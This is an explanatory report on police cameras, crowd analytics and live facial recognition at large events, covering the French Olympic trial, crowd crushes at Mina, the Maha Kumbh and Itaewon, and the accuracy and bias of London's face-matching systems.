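# Police smart glasses, CCTV and crowd analytics at large events: how they work and what they mean for civil liberties

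## What do police set up to watch a large event?

A large event is a gathering that police handle as a single operation, such as a football match, carnival, parade, pilgrimage or Olympic competition. Police watch these events through permanent street cameras, temporary cameras, and cameras that officers carry or wear. Over the past decade they have begun to connect the cameras to software. Some programs estimate the size of a crowd, some detect incidents such as a person climbing onto a railway track, and others compare the faces of passers-by with photographs of people police are looking for. French police and transport operators tested crowd counting and incident detection around the 2024 Olympics, under a law that parliament passed for the purpose. London's Metropolitan Police uses face matching at Notting Hill Carnival. Police chiefs argue that the software helps them find offenders and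 notice trouble in time. Civil-liberties organisations object that it subjects everyone in a crowd to a check, although hardly any of them have given police a reason for one.

### From the camera to the officer

During the 2024 Olympics and Paralympics, the Paris police ran one of these systems at Vaires-sur-Marne, the rowing and canoeing venue east of the city. They used it to watch an uninhabited area across the water that was closed to the public and too large for standing patrols. They did not connect the software to cameras trained on the spectators or the nearby stations. These details come from the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), the report of a committee that French legislators created to evaluate the trial.

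Technicians had put up camera masts there, supplied them with electricity and marked on each camera's picture the zone where an intruder should trigger an alert. The police switched the software on three hours before the first race and off two hours after the last. The masts sent video by radio link to a dedicated server supplied by Wintics, the French firm that developed the software. The software analysed the video live. When a figure entered the zone, it recorded the camera, the time and the type of event, and showed an alert on a police video operator's screen. It did not outline the figure, so the operator had to search the picture for whatever had triggered the alert. If doubt remained, the police could fly a drone over the spot or send nearby patrols, some of them on bicycles. The operator also typed each alert into a spreadsheet, because the software could not produce the log that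 the law required.

When committee members visited on a day of the Paralympics, the software had detected two police patrols that had entered the zone. The members also noted a large number of false alerts at the site, caused by branches moving in the wind and by animals and insects.

Other users of the same software handled the last steps differently. At the SNCF, the national railway, alerts appeared in the video system that operators already used, and operators could check them on any of 11,000 station cameras in the Paris region. The RATP, which runs the Paris metro, put its operators in a separate room. They passed on only the alerts that looked real to the security control room, which decided whether to send a team. Official records can also omit the software's role. When an SNCF operator followed up an alert and saw a man in a closed tunnel, railway police wrote the man up for the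 offence, and their report named the operator but did not mention the software.

Face matching shortens the chain between camera and officer. The College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), part of the official guidance for forces in England and Wales, describes an "engagement officer" who stands near the camera, compares the two pictures behind an alert, with an operator's help if needed, and decides whether to approach the person. Face matching sends an officer to a particular person, who is usually still in sight, whereas the Vaires software sent a patrol to a place.

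### The cameras

Most of the cameras at an event were installed before it. The RATP has more than 14,000, mounted no higher than about 2.7 metres, so each gives a close view of a short stretch of platform or corridor. Many city cameras can turn and zoom, which helps an operator follow someone down a street but causes problems for software, because once the camera moves, the zone a technician drew on the image no longer matches the ground. Cannes, which joined the French trial for its film festival, has 997 cameras, most of them movable, but used 17 in the trial, all fixed or lockable.

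Where permanent cameras do not cover an area, police add temporary ones. The Paris force has "tactical" cameras that officers can clamp to a roof or balcony, plug into the mains and connect over the 4G phone network. They take a few days to install, compared with about a year for a permanent street camera in Paris. Placing them high up protects them from theft and shows more of the crowd, but in less detail, and they have no optical zoom. Phone networks become congested when a crowd arrives, so around the Stade de France the police had to place cameras at a distance and send the pictures over spare optical fibre.

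Cameras for live facial recognition need a closer view. The Metropolitan Police usually mounts them on a van that also holds the computers. From October 2025 to March 2026, it instead fixed them to lampposts in Croydon, south London, and monitored the pictures remotely, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. With either setup, faces are sharp enough to compare in only a small part of the view, which the College of Policing calls the "zone of recognition".

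Drones can follow a moving crowd or look behind a stand. The CNCDH's *Avis sur la surveillance de l'espace public* (2024), an opinion by France's national human-rights commission, notes that they capture more than fixed cameras do and that French legislators have allowed police to fly them over public gatherings since 2022. The French state left drone footage out of its software trial because it judged the products immature, so only people watched the footage from the drone at Vaires. Euronews' *London police to scale up use of drones and live facial recognition* (2026) reported in June that the Metropolitan Police would make more use of drones and live facial recognition.

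A body-worn camera films whatever is in front of an officer, often at conversational distance, usually to record the officer's own encounters. Smart glasses add a display or a phone link. Communications of the ACM's *The New Face of Law Enforcement* described a Chinese model in 2018. A camera in the frame photographs a face, a smartphone sends the picture to a database, and the officer gets a notice if the person is on a list, all within 100 milliseconds according to the article. Unlike a van, which scans whoever passes it, an officer in glasses can walk up to the people he or she wants to scan.

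### What the software does with the video

Crowd analytics estimates how many people are present, how densely they stand and how they move, without identifying anyone. In the French trial, operators often set the density alarm to go off when more than ten people stood at a density above five per square metre. Incident detection flags events on a fixed list. A French decree of August 2023 allowed eight: abandoned objects, weapons, movement against the permitted direction, entry into a closed zone, a person on the ground after a fall, a crowd movement, excessive density, and fire. In France, software that does either job in real time is called algorithmic video surveillance, or VSA.

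Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist while the camera films them. According to the College of Policing's *Live facial recognition*, the software turns each face into a set of numbers and scores its similarity to each face on the list. A score above the similarity threshold, which the police set, triggers an alert. Retrospective facial recognition starts from a recording. The Metropolitan Police takes stills or short clips from CCTV, mobile phones or members of the public and searches them against some of its custody photographs, and a member of staff reviews any match. The force has also planned a six-month trial in which a few frontline and custody officers can photograph a person and search for the face on the spot.

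One camera, such as one over the exit of a railway station near a stadium, can serve all these purposes. Crowd analytics helps staff see that the exit is filling up, without singling anyone out. Incident detection alerts an operator only to someone who does something like step over a barrier. Live facial recognition measures every face that is sharp enough, whether or not the person has done anything to attract attention, and checks it against a list. If the station keeps the recording, an investigator can search it for a face days later. Travellers would notice no difference between these uses, because the camera stays in the same place.

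Running another type of analysis on a camera can cost very little. The French railway SNCF paid the software company Wintics by the camera, and one licence covered any number of uses. During the Olympics it ran 420 analyses on 316 cameras: 161 for abandoned objects, 109 for intrusion, 100 for crowd movements and 50 for density. None matched faces, because the law on the trial forbade it. Picture quality also limits what a camera can do. A camera high on a mast may count heads well but be useless for recognising anyone. But the limit is often a software setting. In December 2024 the CNIL, France's data-protection authority, gave the interior ministry and six municipalities formal notice over their use of Briefcam, a program for searching recorded video that includes a facial-recognition function. The ministry's police did not normally use the function, but the CNIL learned of one investigation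 in which they had.

The CNCDH considers VSA a continuation of ordinary CCTV that also seems to change the nature of CCTV, because the watching becomes systematic. It judges each system by what the software is set to find, and considers facial recognition the most intrusive.

### The terms

Disputes about these systems turn on a few words, and people often quote one figure as if it were another.

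| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | A message from the software telling an officer or operator that it has found a match or an incident | "Intrusion, camera 12, 14:05" appears on an operator's screen |
| False alert | An alert where the person is not the one sought, or the incident did not happen | A branch moves in the wind and the software reports an intruder |
| Missed detection | A wanted person or a real incident that produced no alert | Ten people on a watchlist walk past and the software reports nine |
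| Precision | The share of alerts that are correct | Of 270 abandoned-object alerts at the SNCF during the Olympics, 102 were correct, or 38% |
| Watchlist | The set of face images that live facial recognition looks for | The Metropolitan Police builds one no more than 24 hours before each Croydon operation and deletes it afterwards |
| Biometric data | Data about a person's body or behaviour that someone processes in order to identify that person | The set of numbers that software computes from a face |

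Precision doesn't measure missed detections. A system that raised one correct alert all day and missed fifty wanted people would score 100%. To find what the software missed, somebody has to watch the same video, and the Comité d'évaluation found that French operators rarely had the staff for it. British police forces can put their own officers on a special watchlist and send them through the crowd to see how many the software recognises.

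Proportionality means that an interference with a right must be no greater than its aim justifies. The CNCDH invokes it to argue that a street camera should not, by default, run at every hour of the year. Function creep is the gradual use of a system for purposes, places or people beyond those the authorities approved. An example would have been the RATP using the Olympic software against unlicensed street sellers, as one employee wanted.

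### Why events

Before the Paris Games, France's Olympic intelligence centre analysed the risks with 25 public and private bodies. The gravest risks it listed included attacks by lone gunmen, abandoned bags that bring in bomb-disposal teams and block the flow of spectators, break-ins, and crowds so dense that any incident could set off a surge. Trouble at the Champions League final near Paris in May 2022 had already led the government's delegate for major sporting events to recommend software that counts people and detects crowd movements.

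Police and transport operators also have more video than they can watch. The SNCF owns about 70,000 cameras, 20,000 in stations and 50,000 on trains, and employs a few dozen video operators. Software that picks out which screen to watch is therefore appealing, but it was less useful at the Games than this suggests, because there were so many police, soldiers, stewards and volunteers on the ground that they usually noticed problems unaided. Vaires was the exception among the Paris police's Olympic sites because few people were on the far bank to look. The Comité d'évaluation concluded that the software was more useful at ordinary matches and concerts.

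Large events make it easier to fund and authorise surveillance. By January 2025 the French interior ministry had committed about €886,000 to the software, and the transport operators and Cannes were to reimburse their share. That is little compared with the cost of policing an Olympics, and the state also wanted to encourage a French industry in this kind of AI. French law already let a prefect, the state's representative in a département, authorise cameras for an imminent large gathering without first consulting the usual commission. Parliament then wrote the 2023 Olympics law to cover sporting, recreational and cultural events at particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people. In London, a temporary order gave police wider search powers for the whole of Notting Hill Carnival in August 2026. The Metropolitan Police's *Notting Hill Carnival policing operation* announced more than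 7,000 officers, with additional facial-recognition cameras at the event and on the approaches.

Surveillance of an event is also easier to approve because the event ends. The French trial had to stop on 31 March 2025. The Conseil d'État, which advises the government on draft laws, saw no constitutional objection to an experiment limited in time and place, and the Constitutional Council counted the limit on each authorisation among the safeguards that made the law acceptable. The same limits hampered the test, because police could run the software only around qualifying events, and many of these lasted a few days or a single evening, which was too short for operators to learn where to set the thresholds.

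## How does software count a crowd or flag an incident, and can it prevent a crush?

French operators set their density alarms in people per square metre, which no camera measures directly. Software estimates it by counting the people in part of the picture and then working out how much ground that part covers. An error in either step affects the alarm.

### Counting people

The more obvious way to count a crowd is to detect each person separately. A neural network draws a box around each person it detects and gives the box a confidence score. The program discards boxes with low scores, merges boxes that overlap heavily because they probably show the same person, and counts the rest. This works on a half-empty platform, but in a packed crowd people hide one another, and merging can turn two neighbours into one person. Police had this problem at the Maha Kumbh, a six-week Hindu pilgrimage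 that drew hundreds of millions of visitors to Prayagraj in northern India in early 2025. An officer explained in Gulf News' *India uses AI to stop stampedes at Kumbh Mela* that no complete body was visible at some camera angles, so the system had to count heads or torsos.

Density maps get round this, because the software never has to separate one person from the next. Engineers train the network on photographs in which people have marked the position of every head. In the method that *JHU-CROWD++* (2020) describes, a program replaces each mark with a small, smooth hill of numbers, highest at the head, and scales the hill so that its numbers add up to exactly one. The value of the finished map at a point x is

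Y(x) = Σ N(x − x_g, σ)

where x_g runs over the marked heads, N is the hill and σ sets its width. Since each head contributes one, the whole map adds up to the number of people in the picture. Training continues until the network can produce such a map from a new picture with no marks on it. A half-hidden person might then appear as 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 in four neighbouring cells, which still add up to one.

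*Beyond Counting* (2017), a comparison of such maps, points out that the same sum works for any part of the map. A density alarm needs these local counts. The comparison also found that coarser maps sometimes give better totals. But they blur where people are standing, so a good setting for counting a whole square may be a poor one for finding a jam in its corner. *Crowd Scene Analysis using Deep Learning Techniques* (2025) stresses that accurate counts require either careful tuning or high-quality marked training pictures.

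### From a count to a density

A person near the camera fills far more of the picture than someone at the back, so the software needs to know how the picture relates to the ground. A technician measures the positions of several points on the site, such as the bases of lampposts, and marks the same points in the picture. The software uses them to compute a matrix that converts any position in the picture into a position on the ground. Where cameras overlap, the software can use their matrices to place everyone on one plan and remove people it has counted twice. *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* (Roy Choudhury, Karmakar and Mitra, 2026) describes a crowd-monitoring system that the three engineers built in India. It puts the survey at about 45 minutes for a site with 20 cameras and reports that merging the views cut duplicate counts by 92%.

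Density is the count divided by the area. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software counts 180 people in a zone of 40 square metres, which is 4.5 people per square metre. If the count could be wrong by 15% either way, the true number is between 153 and 207, and the true density is between about 3.8 and 5.2. If the alert level is 5, the true density could be above or below it. The operator could lower the level to 4 to be safe, but then a true density of 3.5 would set off the alarm whenever the software overcounted by 15%.

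No set of cameras covers a whole event, so police need other methods to count everyone there. At the Maha Kumbh they added up the flows through the entrances, interpolated, and checked the result against figures from railway and bus operators. Seoul estimates how many people are in a district from mobile-phone mast signals, according to Kim Han-bin (2026), in *핼러윈 당일 '이태원로 전면 통제'…서울시, 인파 밀집 14곳 집중관리*, a report on the city's Halloween plan. These totals help with planning but cannot reveal a crush, because most of the thirty thousand people in a district can be safely spread out while a few hundred are stuck in an alley.

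### Movement, zones and abandoned bags

To measure movement, software follows people, or patches of the picture, from one frame to the next. It calculates speed and direction from how far and which way they move between frames. To detect wrong-way movement, the software uses an arrow that a technician has drawn on the picture to mark the permitted direction, and raises an alert when someone moves against it for longer than a set time. To detect a surge, it looks for many people speeding up or changing direction together. Multiplying density by speed gives the flow, the number of people crossing each metre of width per second.

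To detect someone entering a marked zone, like the one at Vaires, the software can check whether the bottom edge of the person's box, roughly where their feet are, falls inside the zone. For a line, it checks whether the person has passed from one side to the other. Lines across every gate also give a running total of people inside, but small errors accumulate. If 10,000 people enter and the software misses 2% of them, the total is 200 short before anyone has left.

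Abandonment is harder to define, because a single frame cannot show it. The usual rule combines time and distance. The software picks out a bag, or any patch of the image that isn't part of the normal background, and starts timing when it stops moving. If the object stays put for longer than a set time with nobody inside a set radius, the software sends an alert. Suppose the settings are two minutes and three metres, which are again invented figures. A traveller who leaves a suitcase by a bench and reads the departure board five metres away triggers an alert after two minutes, unless a stranger sits down on the bench.

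Alan Ferbach, who runs the French software firm Videtics, told Laursen (2024), in *A New Olympics Event*, that its alerts rely on a person's position, such as lying on the ground, and not on biometrics. Jonathan Weber, a data scientist interviewed for the same article, said developers first train a network to recognise human shapes and then patterns such as falling or fighting. He expected them to be short of real video of dangerous behaviour. Developers who want software to recognise the start of a crush face the same shortage.

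### How a crush begins

On 12 January 2006 pilgrims died in a crush at Mina, near Mecca, in front of the bridge where they perform a stoning ritual. The ground was flat and practically open, and few people were walking against the flow. In *The Dynamics of Crowd Disasters*, Helbing, Johansson and Al-Abideen reconstructed people's positions and speeds from video recorded between 11:45 and 12:30. The crowd moved smoothly until about 11:53, when stop-and-go waves began that lasted for more than 20 minutes. At 12:19 people were packed so tightly that the crowd carried them in random directions against their will, a state the researchers call crowd turbulence. Some stumbled and fell, becoming obstacles for the people behind them, who could not stop.

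Density explains much of this. Once it passed six people per square metre in any spot, the flow there fell to a third or less, so more people arrived than left and the crowd compressed further. But the flow never stopped completely. *From Crowd Dynamics to Crowd Safety* (2008), another video study, also found people still moving at ten per square metre. Helbing and colleagues therefore proposed a second warning sign, "pressure", which is the local density multiplied by the variance of people's velocities. At Mina the turbulence began when pressure passed 0.02 per second squared, and the accident began when pressure peaked. In a crowd of eight per square metre, pressure reaches 0.02 when people's speeds vary by only about five centimetres per second around the average. In 2005, at the same place, the pressure stayed lower and nobody was hurt.

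Turbulence has also occurred outside the Hajj. At the 2010 Love Parade music festival in Duisburg, it made people stumble and pile up in a domino effect, according to *Crowd Disasters as Systemic Failures* (2012).

This research supports a serious safety case for crowd analytics. At Mina, a camera recorded dangerous conditions building for 26 minutes between the first waves and the turbulence. The psychologist Anna Sieben pointed out in *India*, a Deutsche Welle report (Krishnan, 2025), that people inside a crush often notice nothing wrong until it is too late. Someone watching from above can notice sooner, and software can watch many places at once without needing to identify anyone. Helbing and colleagues judged turbulence practically impossible to control, even with large numbers of security staff, so a warning has to come before it starts.

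The research does not give a single density at which to warn. *Exploring Dense Crowd Dynamics* (2025) reports that crowds at the San Fermín festival in Pamplona begin to sway in large circular movements above about four people per square metre, with hundreds of people moving together. The festival takes place every year, so a density of four does not in itself mean disaster. Helbing and colleagues had to scale their densities by 0.7 to match an older standard curve of walking speed, which they put down to differences in body size between countries. On that scale, six people per square metre at Mina corresponds to 4.2. As a rule of thumb, the densest spot in a crowd is twice as dense as the average, so the invented zone at 4.5 could contain a patch at 9.

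### What a warning has to set off

A warning can prevent a crush only if someone then reduces arrivals or gives the people already there a way out, and there may be very little time. In an invented example, six people enter a forecourt of 200 square metres every second and two leave. The density rises by 1.2 people per square metre every minute, so it goes from 5 to 8 in two and a half minutes. Roy Choudhury and colleagues say that moving guards by manual coordination took an average of 7.8 minutes at earlier Kumbh gatherings. Officers who set out only when the alarm sounds could easily arrive too late, so the barriers, staff and instructions have to be in place beforehand.

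If a venue has no way out, a density alert would mostly show staff that people were trapped. In October 2026, 19 people died in a crush at a Durga Puja pavilion in Kolkata. The retired judge leading the inquiry called the entry and exit routes "pathetically narrow", and early observations indicated that the emergency exit had been locked, according to Prokerala's *Entry and exit routes were pathetically narrow* (2026). The judge had not yet drawn any conclusions.

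### The Maha Kumbh, January 2025

The Maha Kumbh was a test of these methods because the warning system was running when people died. The authorities had about 2,750 cameras across the 4,000-hectare site. The Tribune's *AI based surveillance to boost safety of pilgrims at Maha Kumbh* reports that about 250 had AI functions, while Krishnan puts the number at over 300. The AI cameras estimated density at the bathing steps and counted people entering per minute.

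Early on 29 January, one of the main bathing days, pilgrims pushed towards the point where the rivers meet. One witness told Krishnan that the crowd surged at around 1:45 a.m. The state's chief minister blamed pilgrims who had tried to jump over police barricades. The government first counted 30 dead, then raised the total to 37 after acknowledging a second crush across the river at Jhunsi.

A senior official, speaking anonymously in Context's *Did AI fail to prevent fatal stampede at India's Kumbh festival?* (2025), said that the cameras had sent timely alerts about surges from every junction, but that there were too few police on the ground to prevent the jam. A police official added that while officers rushed to the first crush, a second broke out where few were available. Neither official gave alert times or crowd densities, and the senior official had an obvious reason to defend an expensive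 system that the authorities had advertised widely.

Critics of the government give a similar account of the staffing, though. The People's Union for Civil Liberties, an Indian rights organisation, sent a team to investigate. Most of the journalists the team interviewed blamed officials for relying too much on drones and CCTV while putting far too few officers in the crowd (PUCL, 2025). Krishnan put the number of police on site at over 40,000, so the shortage must have been local, with too few officers in the right places.

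The routes also made the crush more likely. The journalists told PUCL that pilgrims going to and from the river shared the same paths and collided. Most of the pontoon bridges were closed, and PUCL heard that before the 29th only three were open to ordinary pilgrims. PUCL found one eyewitness to the first crush and 13 to the one at Jhunsi. Some of the Jhunsi witnesses said police pushed people back from a bridge and then used batons, which set off the panic. If they are right, the police response helped cause the second crush.

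The former police officer Yashovardhan Azad told Krishnan that the technology had clearly not helped. The deaths alone cannot prove that, because they are equally consistent with late alerts and with early ones that nobody could act on. A timestamped log of alerts would settle the matter. ThePrint's *Maha Kumbh stampede* reported that in March 2025 the state's judicial commission was examining documents and taking officials' statements.

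### The Drishti figures

Roy Choudhury and colleagues report much better results from the same kind of gathering. Their system, Drishti, detects people one by one and converts the count to density. They say it warned of a surge near the meeting of the rivers 11 minutes before the crowd would have become unmanageable. It then sent 14 guards there in 2.1 minutes, and the density stabilised. Nobody can check how the crowd would have behaved without the warning.

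The timing is also puzzling. The engineers do not give the year, but the detection network they used came out in 2023, and Prayagraj has hosted only one Kumbh since then, in 2025. They describe the bathing day of Mauni Amavasya, when the fatal crush happened, but do not mention the crush. Their second case is the victory parade of the cricket team Royal Challengers Bengaluru, where they say new pedestrian routes cleared the congestion. They do not mention that eleven people died in a crush near the city's cricket stadium on 4 June 2025. A judicial inquiry blamed the organisers and senior police for it, according to The Week's *Stadium stampede Inquiry commission blames organisers senior police officials for tragedy* (2025). Perhaps the engineers ran the software on recordings, or on other streets.

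Compared with manual headcounts, the system's density estimates were wrong by an average of 3.2 people per square metre, on densities from 0.5 to 9.8. With an error of that size, a crowd at 7 could register as 3.8, well under an alert level of 5, and a comfortable crowd at 2 could register as 5.2. The average error was largest at night, at 3.8, and both Kumbh crushes happened at night. During the surge at the parade, densities ranged from 4.6 to 8.9. Always guessing 6.75 would have been wrong by at most 2.15, while the system's average error was 3.5. The system also did worse than a fixed guess in two of the other three settings. The engineers may have mislabelled the unit and meant people per zone or per picture, but if they didn't, these estimates are too inaccurate to support an alarm.

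The other headline figure is an F1 score of 0.91 for detecting anomalies. F1 combines precision, here 0.89, with the share of real incidents that the system caught, 0.93. The system raised seven false alerts, which implies roughly 57 correct ones and four missed incidents, so the test was small. Drishti compares each zone with that zone's own previous 30 minutes and flags a departure of more than 2.5 standard deviations, so it detects unusual changes rather than dangerous densities. Under this rule, a zone that had stood at 6.5 people per square metre for half an hour, with a standard deviation of 0.3, would set off no alert until the density passed 7.25, while a nearly empty lane at 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1, would set one off above 0.75. Drishti also raises alerts when a five-minute forecast passes a fixed level, which could catch the crowded zone, but the forecast starts from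 the same density estimates.

### Seoul after Itaewon

Seoul offers better evidence, mainly because the city combined its cameras with a plan for using them. On 29 October 2022, a crush in a narrow, sloping alley in Itaewon, a nightlife district, killed 159 people. A year later, the city connected counting software to its CCTV and sent the software's alerts to disaster-safety teams, according to The Star's *Seoul to adopt crowd alert to avoid repeat of Halloween tragedy* (2023). The South China Morning Post reported that the warning level at a rehearsal with about 150 volunteers was three people per square metre. National police graded streets by slope and width as well as density, and set their highest grade at more than five people per square metre, according to *Police warn of bigger crowds in Mapo, Gangnam this Halloween*.

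By October 2026 Seoul had 1,094 crowd-sensing cameras, 361 of them in the 14 districts it watched most closely for Halloween. When density reached five to six people per square metre, which the city classes as severe, the system automatically alerted city, district, police and fire control rooms. Response measures were already in place, including one-way lanes in the alleys, barriers to keep queues off the pavement, trains that could skip crowded stations, and a street closed to cars, according to Lee's *AI, drones guard nightlife districts as Seoul ramps up Halloween safety measures* (2026). Police could also restrict entry where density became dangerous, according to The Korea Times' *Police to deploy 7,800 personnel nationwide for crowd safety during Halloween* (2026).

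The severe level is close to the density at which crowd flow collapsed at Mina, just above six people per square metre. If a camera averages density over more than a small area, part of the crowd may have passed that point before the alert, so the earlier warnings are important. In Hongdae, another nightlife district, screens and loudspeakers warn pedestrians at "caution", "warning" and "critical" levels, according to Asia Business Daily's *Mapo-gu Installs 'AI Crowd Density Analysis System' in Hongdae*.

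On Halloween 2026 the city counted up to 125,000 people in Hongdae and about 30,000 in Itaewon, according to The Korea Times' *Up to 125,000 gather in Seoul's Hongdae area on Halloween* (2026). Kim Hyo-jin (2026) reports in *'핼러윈' 홍대 12만·이태원 2만 인파⋯경찰 7800명 투입* that Hongdae's signs showed "very crowded" early in the evening, fences kept people moving in one direction, and there was no great disorder in either district. The city's plan put 1,620 of its 3,271 staff in Itaewon and 326 in Hongdae, or about one for every 19 people in Itaewon and one for every 380 in Hongdae. The city seems to have based its plan more on the last disaster than on the size of the crowd, though the police deployment may have narrowed the gap.

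Asia Business Daily's *Halloween Late Night 50,000 Gathered in Hongdae* credited the cameras in 2023, when twice the usual crowd passed without a significant accident. But 1,710 district staff, police and firefighters were also on duty that night. Deadly crushes are so rare that a few safe Halloweens would be likely even without software, and Seoul introduced the cameras, fences and extra staff together, so the outcomes don't show what effect each had. It would be more informative to know how often an alert led staff to close a street or stop a train, and how the density changed afterwards.

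In 2025 Hongdae's signs flashed red for much of the evening, but there were still several dangerous moments, according to Asia Business Daily's *Hongdae Draws 110,000, Returning to Pre-Disaster Levels*. People in costume stopped to take photographs, and the crowd behind them surged forward. Officers were already there, putting up fences and telling people to keep to the right.

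## How does software pick one person out of a crowd, and whom does it get wrong?

The counting software in Hongdae only has to detect people, but live facial recognition has to tell each person apart from everyone else in the street and compare their face with thousands on a list. A mistake can send an officer to the wrong person or cause the software to miss a wanted one.

### From a face to an alert

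A neural network searches each frame of video for faces. The software rotates and scales each face so that the eyes and mouth sit in standard positions, and a second network converts the result into a list of numbers, usually a few hundred. Developers train the second network on several photographs of each of many people, adjusting it until pictures of the same person produce similar lists and pictures of different people produce different ones. The individual numbers don't measure simple features such as the width of a nose. Before the operation, police run every photograph on the watchlist through the same network.

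The software then measures how similar two lists are. A common method scales each list to a length of one, multiplies the numbers pair by pair and adds up the products:

s = Σ aᵢbᵢ

The invented lists (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) have a similarity score of 0.96, while (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) score 0. Companies convert these scores to their own scales, so a threshold of 55 on one product can't be compared directly with a threshold of 0.64 on another.

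The software compares a person's face with the whole watchlist in each of the many frames in which they appear. The system described in the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) keeps the highest similarity score from the time someone is in view. If that score passes the threshold, the software raises an alert showing the passer-by and the closest match on the list. An officer then checks the alert.

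If nobody on the list scores high enough, the software deletes the numbers for that face immediately and permanently, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer*. The trade magazine Security Matters says police keep the data behind a match for up to 24 hours.

### Moving the threshold

The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, has tested several of the systems that British police use. Its test of Corsight's software used video from five police operations in London and Cardiff in the summer of 2022. The testers recruited 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras with some police cadets, and had them walk past the cameras about ten times each, among an estimated 132,000 members of the public. They ran the video with the volunteers' photographs on the watchlist to measure missed detections, then without them to measure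 false alerts. The watchlist also held about 180,000 police custody photographs in both runs.

| Threshold | Walks on which the software recognised a listed volunteer | False alerts in the test | Expected false-alert rate with 18,000 faces on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 48 | 1 in 830 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 21 | 1 in 1,900 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 7 | 1 in 5,700 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 2 | 1 in 20,000 |
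| 63 | 83.1% | 0 | below 1 in 20,000 |

Raising the threshold from 50 to 60 removed 19 of the 21 false alerts, and the software missed about 13% of the walks instead of 8%. With this product, police can therefore stop fewer innocent people in exchange for a fairly small increase in how often they miss the people they are looking for.

The detection rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use. The testers photographed the volunteers for the watchlist on the same day as the walks, whereas a custody photograph can be years old. They also told the volunteers not to look down at their phones while walking towards the camera, and it was sunny every time. Even so, at threshold 55 the share of walks recognised ranged from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% on another at Piccadilly Circus, a wider gap than that between ethnic groups.

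A longer watchlist also produces more false alerts, because each extra face is another chance for a stranger to resemble someone on it. A list ten times as long produces about ten times as many false alerts, while the chance of recognising a listed person who walks past hardly changes. The Metropolitan Police's lists grew from 16,843 faces in early January 2026 to 18,749 on the first day of Notting Hill Carnival, according to the force's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), which would raise false alerts by about 11% if nothing else changed. The extra false alerts are worth accepting if the added people are likely to turn up. If those people are in another city, adding them brings only false alerts.

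### Rare errors and rare suspects

How much an officer can trust an alert also depends on how many wanted people are in the crowd. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 people walk past the cameras, and that the software raises one false alert for every 10,000 faces and detects 80% of wanted people. If 20 wanted people are present, it finds 16 of them and raises 10 false alerts, so 38% of its alerts are false. If only two are present, the same software with the same error rates finds 1.6 on average and still raises 10 false alerts, so about 86% of its alerts are false.

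In general, the false share of alerts is

fN / (fN + dW)

where f is the rate of false alerts per face, N the number of people who are not on the list, d the share of wanted people detected and W the number of wanted people who walk past. Raising the threshold lowers f and, more slowly, d. Say it halves the false alerts in the example and cuts detection to 75%. With 20 wanted people present, a quarter of the alerts are now false. With two, 77% still are.

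British Transport Police, who police the railways, had scanned more than 330,000 faces at London stations by June 2026, with one false alert and no correct ones, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), a statement by the British civil-liberties group Big Brother Watch. One false alert in 330,000 faces is an excellent rate, but it was also the only alert. By late September the force had scanned over 500,000 faces and spent £320,000, still with one false match and no arrests resulting directly from the technology, according to Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026). These counts don't show whether hardly anyone on the watchlist used those stations or whether some did and the software missed them.

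Most of the Metropolitan Police's alerts in 2026 have been correct. Its table for the year lists 295 operations up to 16 October, with a total of about 4.65 million faces, 2,880 alerts and 17 confirmed false alerts. That is about one false alert per 270,000 faces, or one per 170 alerts. The force lists about 50 more alerts as true but unconfirmed. Even if all of those were wrong, 2.3% of alerts would be false. In 2020, 87.5% of the force's alerts were false, according to the local news site South West Londoner.

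The low false-alert rate per face would not have kept most alerts correct without so many listed people walking past. The College of Policing's guidance suggests keeping false alerts below one per 1,000 faces in most operations. A system that only just met this standard would have raised about 4,650 false alerts on the same 4.65 million faces. Added to the roughly 2,860 alerts that the force did not find to be false, these would have made about 62% of all alerts wrong, so a force could follow the guidance and still send its officers mostly to the wrong people.

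Applying one product's false alert rate to another is also risky. At the rate of one in 5,700 that the laboratory expects from Corsight at threshold 55, London's faces would have produced about 800 false alerts instead of 17. The comparison is inexact because the Metropolitan Police used software from the Japanese company NEC when the laboratory tested their system, they set their own threshold, and the number of faces in their table is an estimate.

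A short run without errors is also weak evidence of accuracy. Sussex Police called its system "100 percent" accurate after it scanned 180,000 faces and produced 61 alerts, none of them false, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. Even if one alert in 20 were wrong in the long run, 61 correct alerts in a row would still occur about one time in 23. Such records also leave out missed detections. The Metropolitan Police's table, for example, has no column for wanted people who walked past unrecognised.

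### Who is wrongly flagged

Between September 2024 and September 2025 the Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces and wrongly flagged 10 people. Eight of them were Black. The force said the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. Big Brother Watch called the figure disturbing.

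Ten cases are too few to measure the size of a bias, but they can reveal a large one. Whether these do depends on what share of the people scanned were Black, which the force's deployment table does not record. If one in five were, and the software treated everyone alike, the chance that at least eight of the 10 would be Black is less than one in 10,000. If two in five were, it is about one in 80. The result would be consistent with chance, by the usual 5% standard, only if about half the people scanned were Black. South West Londoner found that police held almost half of the 2025 operations in wards with a larger Black population than the London average, but that alone would not make half the passers-by Black. The force's statement is hard to accept without the comparison behind it.

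The software may not be the only cause. If a watchlist contains many Black men, a Black man walking past has more potential lookalikes on it, even when the software is equally accurate for everyone. Big Brother Watch's investigations lead told South West Londoner that ethnic minorities are over-represented on the lists. A better algorithm would not fix an unbalanced list.

The risk to any one person is small. If one in five of the three million passers-by were Black, a figure made up for illustration, the software wrongly flagged about one in 75,000 Black passers-by and one in 1.2 million other people.

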